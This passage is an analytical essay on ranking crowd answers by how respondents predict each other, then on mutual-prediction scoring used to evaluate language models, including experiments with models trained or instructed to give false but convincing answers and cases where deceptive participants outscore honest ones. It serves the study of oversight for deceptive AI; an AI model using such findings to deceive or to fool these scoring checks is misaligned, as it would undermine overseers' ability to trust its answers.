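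Kong and colleagues explain the asymmetry with Tversky and Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, logical thinking. Someone who solves the puzzle probably thinks of 3 first and reaches 4 only after more thought. So she knows the tempting answer, while a person who stopped at 3 never thought of 4.

Economists make a similar assumption about games in level-k theory. Suppose each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A naive player picks at random, a level-1 player expects an average of 50 and picks 33, and a level-2 player expects an average of 33 and picks 22. In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017) had participants predict how other people had played various games. The participants often expected a few naive players and others who chose the best response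 to naive play.

People may also suspect that others think further than they do, a possibility Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022) examined in an experiment on games. The ranking can still hold if a respondent who answers 3 suspects a trick, as long as she can't name the answer it leads to.

### The model behind the matrix

In the general model, each respondent belongs to a type. A share pₜ of the crowd is of type *t*, and each type has its own probabilities of giving each answer. To make a prediction, a respondent imagines how someone of a particular type would think, possibly her own, and reports an answer that this type might give. The probability that someone answers *a* and predicts *g* is then

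M(a,g) = Σ wₜ(a) × Λ(t,u) × wᵤ(g), summed over all pairs of types *t* and *u*

Here wₜ(a) is the probability that type *t* answers *a*, and Λ(t,u) is the probability that a respondent is of type *t* and imagines type *u*. In matrix notation this is M = WᵀΛW, where W contains the types' answer probabilities. The operator observes only M and has to infer W and Λ from it.

The key assumption is that nobody can imagine a type more sophisticated than their own, so Λ is upper triangular when the types are listed from most to least sophisticated. A sophisticated type doesn't have to foresee every type below it, whereas Kong and Schoenebeck's payment scheme assumes that experts do.

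In the paper's own example, 70% of people are intuitive thinkers, who answer 3 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2. They can imagine only their own type. The other 30% are careful thinkers, who always answer 4 and imagine each type half the time. So Λ has 0.15 and 0.15 in the row for careful thinkers, and 0 and 0.7 in the row for intuitive ones. The formula gives this matrix:

| | Predicts 4 | Predicts 3 | Predicts 6 |
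|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 4 | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Answers 3 | 0% | 44.8% | 11.2% |
| Answers 6 | 0% | 11.2% | 2.8% |

The 12%, for example, is the 15% of people who are careful and imagine an intuitive thinker, times the 0.8 probability that an intuitive thinker answers 3. No order of the three answers makes this matrix upper triangular, because people who answer 3 and people who answer 6 anticipate each other's answers. Both groups belong to the same type, so the matrix becomes upper triangular when 3 and 6 are treated as one level.

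Kong and colleagues prove that the types' answers can be recovered from M if every type gives some answer that no other type gives. Their proof also assumes that each type sometimes predicts its own answers. The predictions don't always determine a unique order of the types. If no type ever predicts another type's answers, every order fits equally well.

### From replies to a ranking

Real replies never fit the model exactly, so the practical algorithm looks for the order that comes closest:

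1. Merge answers that mean the same, such as "0.5" and "50%", and drop any answer given by only one person or by 3% of respondents or fewer.
2. Count how many people gave each combination of answer and prediction. People may make several predictions or none.
3. For each possible order of the answers, add up the squares of the counts above the diagonal.
4. Choose the order with the largest sum. If two orders tie, put the more popular answer higher.

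The counts are squared because the fit is measured by squared error. A perfect hierarchy would have zeros below the diagonal, so every count there is an error. The order with the largest sum above the diagonal has the smallest sum below it. In the paper's example, this algorithm ranks 4 first and breaks the tie between 3 and 6 in favour of 3. A variant that also tests groupings of answers into shared levels would put 3 and 6 together.

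Six answers have 720 possible orders, but ten have over 3.6 million. Kong and colleagues avoid checking every order by building the best order for a large set of answers from the best orders for smaller sets.

For the circle puzzle, the algorithm chose the order 4, 2, 3, 6, 9, 1. The table leaves out people who predicted their own answer, because those counts don't affect the order.

| Answer | Supporters | Predict 4 | Predict 2 | Predict 3 | Predict 6 | Predict 9 | Predict 1 |
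|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | – | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 134 | 4 | 2 | – | 28 | 21 | 5 |
| 6 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 13 | – | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | – |

The squares above the diagonal add up to 1,401 and those below it to 247. The correct answer, 4, ranks above 3 because 11 of the 16 people who gave it predicted that others would answer 3, while only 4 of the 134 people who answered 3 predicted that others would answer 4.

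The algorithm compares these numbers as counts rather than percentages, which favours large groups. If just 12 of the 134 (9%) had foreseen 4, the answer 3 would have ranked above 4. The top answer would then have been 2, which is also wrong. Only eight people answered 2, but five of them foresaw 3, while only two of the people who answered 3 foresaw 2.

### The experiments

Kong and colleagues tested the method on 152 questions with known answers. They told respondents not to look anything up and allowed "I do not know" as an answer. Many of the respondents were students at leading Chinese universities.

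| Subject | Questions | Respondents per questionnaire | Top-ranked answer correct | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35 | 28 to 247 | 29 | 24 |
| The board game Go | 30 | 28 to 76 | 28 | 23 |
| General knowledge | 44 | 28 to 298 | 41 | 35 |
| Pronunciation of Chinese characters | 43 | 35 to 105 | 36 | 34 |
| All | 152 | | 134 (88%) | 116 (76%) |

The method made 18 errors, compared with 36 for plurality voting. The variant with shared levels did almost as well, with 133 correct answers. The improvement was smallest for pronunciation, at two questions.

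Some of the mathematics problems were classic puzzles known for their tempting wrong answers, which suits the method. But the method also did better on the Go problems, where the mistakes aren't famous. In one of them, 13 people chose a move that would soon capture a stone, and only 5 found the correct move, which looks worse at first. The algorithm ranked the correct move highest.

The largest majority the ranking overruled was on which river forms the border between China and North Korea. The Yalu got 74 votes, and the correct answer, the Yalu and the Tumen, got three. If only two people had given the correct answer, the 3% cut-off would have removed it before the ranking began.

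The taxicab problem gave a more detailed hierarchy. In a city where 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says a taxi was blue. The probability that it was blue is 0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 41%, but most people say 80%, which ignores how rare blue taxis are. The algorithm ranked the answers in the order 41%, 50%, 80%, 12%, 15%, 20%.

People who answered 41% predicted that others would answer 80%, but not that others would answer 12% or 20%. People who answered 80% did predict those two answers. Peking University's *What If The Majority Is Wrong?*, a post about the research, summarises this as experts failing to predict laymen when people in the middle can. An earlier version of the paper suggests this may be because there are too few people at the top to mention every mistake, or because it takes too much effort to imagine a way of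 thinking very different from one's own.

The lower levels don't necessarily reflect the quality of the reasoning. People who answered 12% probably multiplied 15% by 80%, which is the first step of the correct calculation, but they rank below people who ignored the 15%.

Kong and colleagues also asked a class why bar chairs are high, a question with no answer key. The most common answer was that the counter is high, and the top-ranked one was that it allows better eye contact with people who are standing. Eye contact may be the more fundamental reason, since it would explain the high counter too, but nobody can check that. The researchers also had to sort the replies into groups by hand before they could count them.

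### Where the ranking goes wrong

On some very hard questions, none of the respondents gave the correct answer, so no method of choosing among their answers could have found it. The algorithm still ranks one of the wrong answers first. If the 16 people who solved the circle puzzle had not answered, it would have ranked the incorrect answer 2 first.

Questions with few possible answers are also unsuitable, because foreseeing the other answers takes no expertise. For example, anyone who answers "yes" to a yes/no question can think of "no". Kong and colleagues recommend the surprisingly popular rule for such questions.

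A similar problem arose with a question about which Chinese dynasty first called its ruler *Wang*, or king. The correct answer is the Shang, but the algorithm chose the Zhou. The Xia, Shang and Zhou dynasties were consecutive and are usually mentioned together, so people who chose one could easily name the others. Those who chose the Zhou predicted the Shang 12 times, while those who chose the Shang predicted the Zhou 9 times, and this small difference decided which ranked higher.

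The counts below the diagonal give some warning of such failures. Excluding the diagonal, they account for 28% of the sum of squares in the dynasty question and 15% in the circle puzzle. Kong and colleagues found that the model fitted better on questions where the top answer was correct, and suggest using the fit to measure reliability.

The fit does not protect against people who lie. If eight more people had joined the circle experiment, all answering 7 and predicting both 3 and 4, and nobody else had thought of 7, it would have ranked first. To win a plurality vote, 7 would have needed at least 135 votes. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their method seems easier to manipulate than a plurality vote, and they leave it to future research to find incentives for honest replies.

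### A fringe that knows the mainstream answer

Honest respondents can cause the same failure. Suppose 100 people answer the question "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" Six believe the Earl of Oxford wrote Shakespeare's plays and know what everybody else thinks. Only one of the other 94 thinks of Oxford when predicting other people's answers.

| | Predicts Oxford | Predicts Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Answers Oxford | 0 | 6 |
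| Answers Shakespeare | 1 | 93 |

The algorithm compares 6² = 36 with 1² = 1 and ranks Oxford first. The fit is also much better than in the circle puzzle, so the reliability measure would make the operator more confident in the wrong answer.

With Maine in place of Oxford and Florida in place of Shakespeare, the same table could describe answers to the question about the state closest to Africa, and the six dissenters would be right. No algorithm that uses only this table can choose correctly in both cases. Fringe believers and experts both know the usual answer and reject it, and the table doesn't show whether they had a good reason.

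Kong and colleagues warn that their method isn't suitable when people "agree to disagree", meaning that they know each other's answers but keep their own. That describes the dynasty question. In the *Hamlet* example, only one side knows the other's answer, as the model assumes for experts.

A defender could reply that the method ranks levels of thinking, not truth, and that the Oxford supporters have considered an alternative that the others haven't. This is consistent with the model, but it gives the operator no reason to adopt the top answer. For that, she would have to rely on the method's record of 134 correct answers out of 152. That record comes from puzzles, Go problems and quiz questions, which rarely attract organised groups with fringe views, so it is weak evidence that the method works on contested questions in history, medicine or politics.

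A better defence is that many fringe theories are more widely known than believed. If seven of the 94 had thought of Oxford, Shakespeare would have ranked first, by 49 to 36. A famous conspiracy theory would probably fail in this way, because many people who reject it would mention it, so the danger is greatest with obscure theories. But the same effect can count against a correct minority if most people have heard its answer and dismissed it.

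### Data that could separate experts from a fringe

Asking for percentages wouldn't solve the problem, because Oxford would also be surprisingly popular if the 94 expected almost nobody to choose it.

The operator could instead show everyone the full list of answers, with a short argument for each, and let them answer again. Many people who said 3 in the circle puzzle would probably switch to 4 once they read about the path of the centre, and few would switch the other way. If hardly any Shakespeare supporters switch to Oxford, the operator learns that not having thought of Oxford isn't the only reason they reject him. This works best when a correct argument is easy to recognise. A misleading argument can also persuade people, and a correct one may be too technical to persuade anyone.

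A second source of evidence is a short test on the same subject with known answers. The operator should look at how the highest scorers answer the open question. Comparing the two groups' average scores could mislead her, because people who hold a fringe theory often know many facts about it. If most people who do well on other geometry problems answer 4, that supports 4. If most people who know a lot about Elizabethan theatre answer Shakespeare, the six Oxford supporters are probably a fringe. Kong and colleagues' mathematics questionnaires contained five or ten problems each, so their data would allow such a check, but their algorithm analyses each question separately.

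## Language models ranked by how well their answers predict each other

In the circle puzzle, respondents had to predict how other people would answer. A language model can make these predictions instead. The operator uses it to estimate how likely one respondent's answer is, before and after giving the model someone else's answer, and checks whether the estimate improves. Respondents only have to answer the question, and they can be language models themselves. In this section, expertise means how often a respondent is right, although some of the tests measure honesty or effort instead.

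### Paying for a better prediction

The payment rule was originally meant for people. Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, imagine three friends who have watched a political debate. Chloe, the source, says who she thinks won. Bob, the target, does the same. Alice predicts Bob's report twice, before and after she learns Chloe's. If *q* and *q⁺* are the probabilities that Alice's first and second predictions gave to what Bob actually reported, the payments are:

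Alice: ln q + ln q⁺

Bob: 0

Chloe: ln q⁺ − 3 ln q

Suppose Alice at first thinks Bob is equally likely to name either candidate. She knows that Bob and Chloe agree 70% of the time, so when Chloe names the first candidate, Alice raises her probability that Bob will too to 0.7. If Bob also names that candidate, Chloe earns ln 0.7 − 3 ln 0.5 = 1.72. Only the first term depends on Chloe's report, so she earns the most by making Alice's second prediction as accurate as possible. On average, an honest report raises Alice's score by 0.08, while a false one lowers it by 0.26.

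The factor of three makes the three payments add up to 2(ln q⁺ − ln q), which is twice the improvement in Alice's prediction. The average improvement is the mutual information between Bob's and Chloe's reports, given what Alice already knows. Information monotonicity means the friends can't raise this average by distorting their reports. The operator decides at random whether Bob or Chloe is the target, so Bob also has a reason to be honest.

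Schoenebeck and Yu prove that honesty is strictly the best choice for each friend if the others are honest, and that the group earns less under any other strategies except a relabelling of the answers. The proof assumes that the friends have a common prior, and that any two different opinions Bob or Chloe might hold lead to different predictions in at least some cases. One question is enough, and the friends can care about different things, such as argument or presentation.

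A second version pays Bob instead of Chloe for the improvement. The information score in the Bayesian truth serum is a special case where the first prediction is one respondent's and the improved prediction is the actual share of answers. This version depends on the logarithmic rule to reward truth-telling. Schoenebeck and Yu construct a case with a quadratic rule in which Bob earns 0.088 by telling the truth and 0.099 by misreporting.

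### Written reviews

Schoenebeck and Yu suggest replacing Alice with a learning algorithm, so that nobody has to state probabilities. They warn that the algorithm may need the item under review as an input. For example, two critics might agree about dramas and disagree about comedies, and an algorithm without information about the film can't predict which pattern will apply.

In 2024, Lu and colleagues used a language model in this role to score written reviews. An open model can provide the probability of a second review, word by word, given the first. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so the operator can instead have the model split the second review into separate judgements and rate how strongly the first review contradicts or supports each one, from −3 to 3. The rating method worked less well on conference reviews.

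Replacing a review with one of a different paper or restaurant lowered the average score, as did deleting every other sentence. The table covers the harder test described earlier, in which machine-written reviews of conference papers replaced human ones. Each row is based on 500 comparisons. The last column is an illustrative calculation that assumes the differences are normally distributed, as they roughly appear to be in the paper's plots.

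| Replacement | Predictor sees the abstract | Average drop in score | Standard deviation | Human review scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 10.0 | 19.3 | 70% |
| GPT-4 | No | 2.9 | 20.5 | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 9.2 | 14.2 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 5.4 | 14.7 | 64% |

The averages are in the right order if the human reviews really were better, but a single score is weak evidence of a review's quality. Even with the abstract, the operator would need about 29 comparisons before the average advantage over GPT-4 reached 1.96 standard errors. Few reviewers read that many papers for one conference. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a score used to measure quality should rarely rank the worse review higher.

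They proposed using the scores to test language models on new papers, which are unlikely to be in their training data. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024), from the same group, does this with papers and reviews from the 2023 ICLR conference. Its metric estimates the mutual information between a model's review and a reference review, and the reference review doesn't have to be correct.

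### Models as respondents

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use other models' answers as the reference. Their aim is to evaluate and train models that may know more than anyone available to check them. The models under evaluation are the participants, and each takes a turn as source and as target. A separate predictor model, which the paper calls the "expert", takes Alice's place. For each source and target, the operator does the following:

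1. He collects both participants' answers to the question.
2. He shows the predictor three earlier questions with the target's answers, followed by the new question, and calculates the probability that the predictor gives to the target's exact answer.
3. He repeats the calculation with the source's answers to all four questions included.
4. He credits the source with the increase in the logarithm of the probability.

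If Aₛ and Aₜ are the two answers, the source's total is

score = Σ [ln P(Aₜ|Aₛ) − ln P(Aₜ)], summed over the other participants *t*

With several predictor models, the operator also adds up or averages their results.

Suppose two models answer 3 to the circle puzzle and a third answers 4, which is correct. Before receiving a source, the predictor assigns a probability of 0.6 to 3 and 0.4 to 4.

| Source's answer | Target's answer | Probability without source | Probability with source | Score |
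|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.17 | −0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.88 |

Each model that answered 3 gets 0.33 − 0.88 = −0.55, and the one that answered 4 gets −1.75. The model with the right answer comes last, as it would if models were rewarded for agreeing. The operator has to hope that, over many questions, the models that know more also give the answers most closely related to the other models' answers.

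The answers in the experiments were several hundred words long and included the reasoning. The final answer is a small part of each one, so the score depends mainly on how well one chain of reasoning helps to predict another.

Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed source can help the predictor imitate a less informed target, but not the reverse. This resembles Kong and Schoenebeck's assumption that experts know what others will say. However, the formula doesn't reward this difference if the predictor's probabilities are consistent with each other. By Bayes' rule,

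P(Aₜ|Aₛ) / P(Aₜ) = P(Aₛ|Aₜ) / P(Aₛ)

so each of two participants earns the same amount for predicting the other, as in the last two rows of the table. With only two participants, an honest model and a deceptive one would always tie. With three, the difference between any two depends only on how closely each is related to the third.

Real language models don't give perfectly consistent probabilities, so two participants can get different scores. The main algorithm also pairs each answer with itself, which the proofs leave out, and this could also make their scores differ. The experiments often gave two participants different scores, but the theorems don't explain why.

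### What the theorems guarantee

In both theorems, a participant is honest if it reports its own answer, whether or not that answer is true. The first theorem assumes that all participants and predictor models share a prior, which the operator doesn't need to know. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives the participants a higher expected score. The proof repeats the argument from mutual information.

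Qiu and colleagues drop the factor of three from the source's reward to make the scores more stable. Without that factor, the group may get a higher total reward from uninformative answers, because the predictor model's reward, ln P(Aₜ|Aₛ) + ln P(Aₜ), is highest when every answer is easy to predict. This didn't matter in their experiments because they never trained the predictor on its reward.

Models from different developers may not share a prior, so the second theorem allows them to disagree. It assumes that the priors of participants and predictors are independent draws from the same population, and that two quantities have upper limits:

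- I₀ limits how strongly any prior relates one participant's answer to another's. It is the largest possible value of |ln P(Aₜ|Aₛ) − ln P(Aₜ)|.
- L₀ limits how much two priors can disagree about the probability of an answer. It is the largest possible logarithm of the ratio between them.

Then, with probability 1 − δ, no participant can gain more than ε by lying while the others are honest, provided that the number of participants and the number of predictor models are both at least

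[16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] × ln[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ]

where |A| is the number of possible answers. The predictors' probabilities must be averaged before the operator takes the logarithm.

The theorem can require a very large number of participants. Suppose a question has four options and nobody gives any of them a probability below 1%, even after seeing another answer. I₀ and L₀ are then at most ln 97 ≈ 4.6 each. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 7,500 participants and as many predictors. If the answers are texts of up to 1,023 characters, it requires more than seven million, even with the same limits on disagreement. The experiments used groups of two to six participants, often with one predictor. Groups this small may still work, since the theorem gives a sufficient number, not the minimum, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

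The theorems also assume that models try to maximise their scores, either because they were trained to or because they reason about the evaluation. Ordinary models do neither, so experiments are needed to show whether the scores can rank them.

### Larger models and retrained ones

Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and general knowledge. They turned them all into questions with free-form answers and used the answer keys only to check the results.

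The participants in the first experiment were Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and the predictor had 7 billion. Larger participants tended to score higher, so a small model's probabilities could put much larger models in roughly the right order. But all three participants belong to one family, and the paper partly relies on size as a stand-in for reasoning quality.

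A second experiment used the scores for training. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore its accuracy by training it on 120,000 pairs of answers, in which one answer had a high mutual-prediction score and the other a low one. The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair.

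The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the predictor had only 0.135 billion parameters. Preferences from a language model that rated each answer directly worked less well, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

The scores could restore truthfulness without identifying new knowledge. The answers came from four copies of the same Llama model, and only one had instructions to deceive, so a method that favoured the typical answer would also have favoured honesty. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that hadn't been taught to deceive. The result is good evidence that the scores can restore truthfulness when most of the models in the pool are honest, but it doesn't show that they can make a model more accurate than it originally was.

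In further tests, the honest and deceptive participants were the same model, but the deceptive ones were instructed to give false but convincing answers. A judge did worse than random guessing at telling them apart when the participants were 5 to 20 times its size. Mutual prediction worked well even when the participants were over 100 times the predictor's size.

Instructions to lie are an artificial form of deception, so Qiu and colleagues also tested MisleadLM, a model that learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback. Small predictors again worked better than large ones. They also did better when the participants came from three model families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, which makes it less likely that models score higher just because they belong to the largest group.

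Judging and predicting require different abilities. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) has models rank anonymous answers from the whole group, including their own, so each model must be able to recognise a good answer. A predictor only has to recognise that two answers are related, which may explain why a much smaller model can be the predictor.

### Where the scores fail

Across all domains, the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.50, but it varied widely by subject.

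| Subject | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

In the humanities the scores barely predicted accuracy, and in general knowledge higher scores went with lower accuracy. Part of each correlation may reflect differences between domains, since an easy domain could have both accurate and predictable answers. Qiu and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of models within each domain, and found that the model with the higher score tended to be more accurate. They think the scores may resist deception better in science and mathematics because models' priors differ less there. Shared misconceptions could also contribute, since a popular false belief about history is easier to predict than an algebra mistake.

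Another test correlated the score of each individual answer with whether it was correct. The participants had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters.

| Size of predictor or judge (billions of parameters) | Mutual prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The best predictor did slightly worse than the largest judge, and the largest predictor tended to give higher scores to wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the statistic, because the correlation between a continuous score and a yes/no outcome can be low even if the score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. But if scores are normally distributed and half the answers are correct, perfect separation gives a correlation of 0.80, so the statistic can't account for most of the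 gap or for a negative correlation.

An operator who chose the wrong predictor could thus rank answers in reverse. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several predictors on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. This precaution is sensible, but it requires some answers that can be checked, and a predictor that works on mathematics may not work on history.

The ranking also depends on how many participants are deceptive. With four Llama participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest models, but when two or three were deceptive, the deceivers scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter predictor, the honest participants still scored higher when the pool was evenly split, but results were mixed with three deceivers. Even then, a participant generally raised its score by switching to honesty while the others' answers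 stayed the same, so the incentive to be honest can remain when the ranking is unreliable.

### Why a weaker predictor might do better

Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage of small predictors by comparing the scoring system to a trial. A juror (the predictor) has to predict what the defendant (the target) will say and can listen to an informant (the source). A capable juror can work out the answer alone, so the informant makes little difference, but a weak juror has to rely on the informant, so honest testimony helps a lot and false testimony is very harmful. A weak juror therefore widens the gap between honest and deceptive informants' scores.

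The explanation assumes the defendant is honest. If he is lying, an informant who tells the same lie is more helpful than one who tells the truth. The juror must also be able to follow the testimony, which fits the table above, where the predictor with 0.5 billion parameters did better than the two smaller ones.

A strong juror who ignores the informant should give honest and deceptive informants similar scores. That would explain a correlation near zero for large predictors, but not one of −0.16. Something else must have made wrong answers more helpful to the largest predictor, and the juror comparison doesn't show what it was.

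Factors other than size also matter. The next table shows how often an honest participant scored higher than a deceptive copy of the same model when they were the only two in the pool. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Predictor | Mistral 7 | Qwen2.5 7 | Qwen2.5 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7 | 53.1% | 67.3% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7 | 76.7% | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3 | 70.2% | 44.3% | 50.1% |
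| Qwen2.5 1.5 | 78.8% | 76.9% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5 | 74.4% | 80.3% | 66.9% |
| SmolLM 0.36 | 71.7% | 78.5% | 71.3% |

The largest Qwen predictor did well even with participants a fourteenth of its size, where the juror explanation implies poor results. The next size down did worse than a coin toss with participants more than twice its size. The two predictors with 7 billion parameters also differed greatly. These results support using small predictors in some cases, but not a general rule that a wider gap in size makes the scores more reliable.

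Small predictors may also respond more to wording than to content. Rewriting the participants' answers before scoring them, as Lu and colleagues did with reviews, would test this. If a small predictor then loses its advantage, the advantage probably came from similar phrasing.

### Errors that models share

Mutual prediction works best if correct answers resemble each other and mistakes don't. But language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. The rate was 97% for two closely related Llama models on one set of benchmarks, and 99.9% for two models from different companies with no publicly known connection. More accurate models also tended to share more errors.

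In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, and the paper concludes that the group "knows" the answer but no unsupervised rule can recover it. The comparison with majority voting doesn't show that other unsupervised rules would fail. The 98.4% also doesn't prove that some model knew the answer each time, because on questions with four options, at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

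*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four were wrong on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident, so their confidence wouldn't have helped the operator spot the error. The sample is small, though, and the paper calls this analysis exploratory.

Two models can give the same wrong answer because they resemble each other or because the question has one especially tempting wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to separate these causes. It calculates how often both models give the same wrong answer, out of all pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong. If two models err independently, each 20% of the time, and choose evenly among three wrong options, the result is (0.2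 × 0.2 / 3) / 0.36 = 3.7%. If they always make the same mistakes, it is 100%. The study then compares the actual figure with the one expected from the two models' error rates and from how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same questions.

That distinction is useful for choosing a varied panel of models, but either cause can make a mutual-prediction score misleading. To see by how much, suppose the three pupils in the earlier example of the mistaken teacher are language models that learned from the same flawed source and are each right 58% of the time, and the fourth respondent is a model with different training that is right 90% of the time. If "true" and "false" are equally common, two pupils match 82% of the time, which gives mutual information of 0.222, while a pupil and the fourth model match 56.4% of the time, which gives 0.008.

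With an ideal predictor, each pupil's expected score per question is 2 × 0.222 + 0.008 = 0.45, and the fourth model's is 3 × 0.008 = 0.02. The least accurate models score about 18 times as high as the most accurate one. This doesn't contradict either theorem, because all four models are honest. A better predictor or more questions wouldn't help, because the scores correctly measure how closely the answers are related.

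Using a human review as the reference, as in the tests on conference papers, offers some protection if people and models make different mistakes. Choosing models from several developers may also help, although the 99.9% figure shows that models from different developers can still make the same mistakes.

The models that took part in Qiu and colleagues' experiments are well behind the leading models of late 2026, as are the models that wrote and scored the conference reviews. The newer studies of shared errors don't calculate mutual-prediction scores, so they can't show how well the method ranks current models. Testing this would require only the current models' written answers and a small predictor that the operator can run himself, without access to the current models' internal probabilities. The most informative test questions would have known answers and divide the most accurate model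 from the rest.
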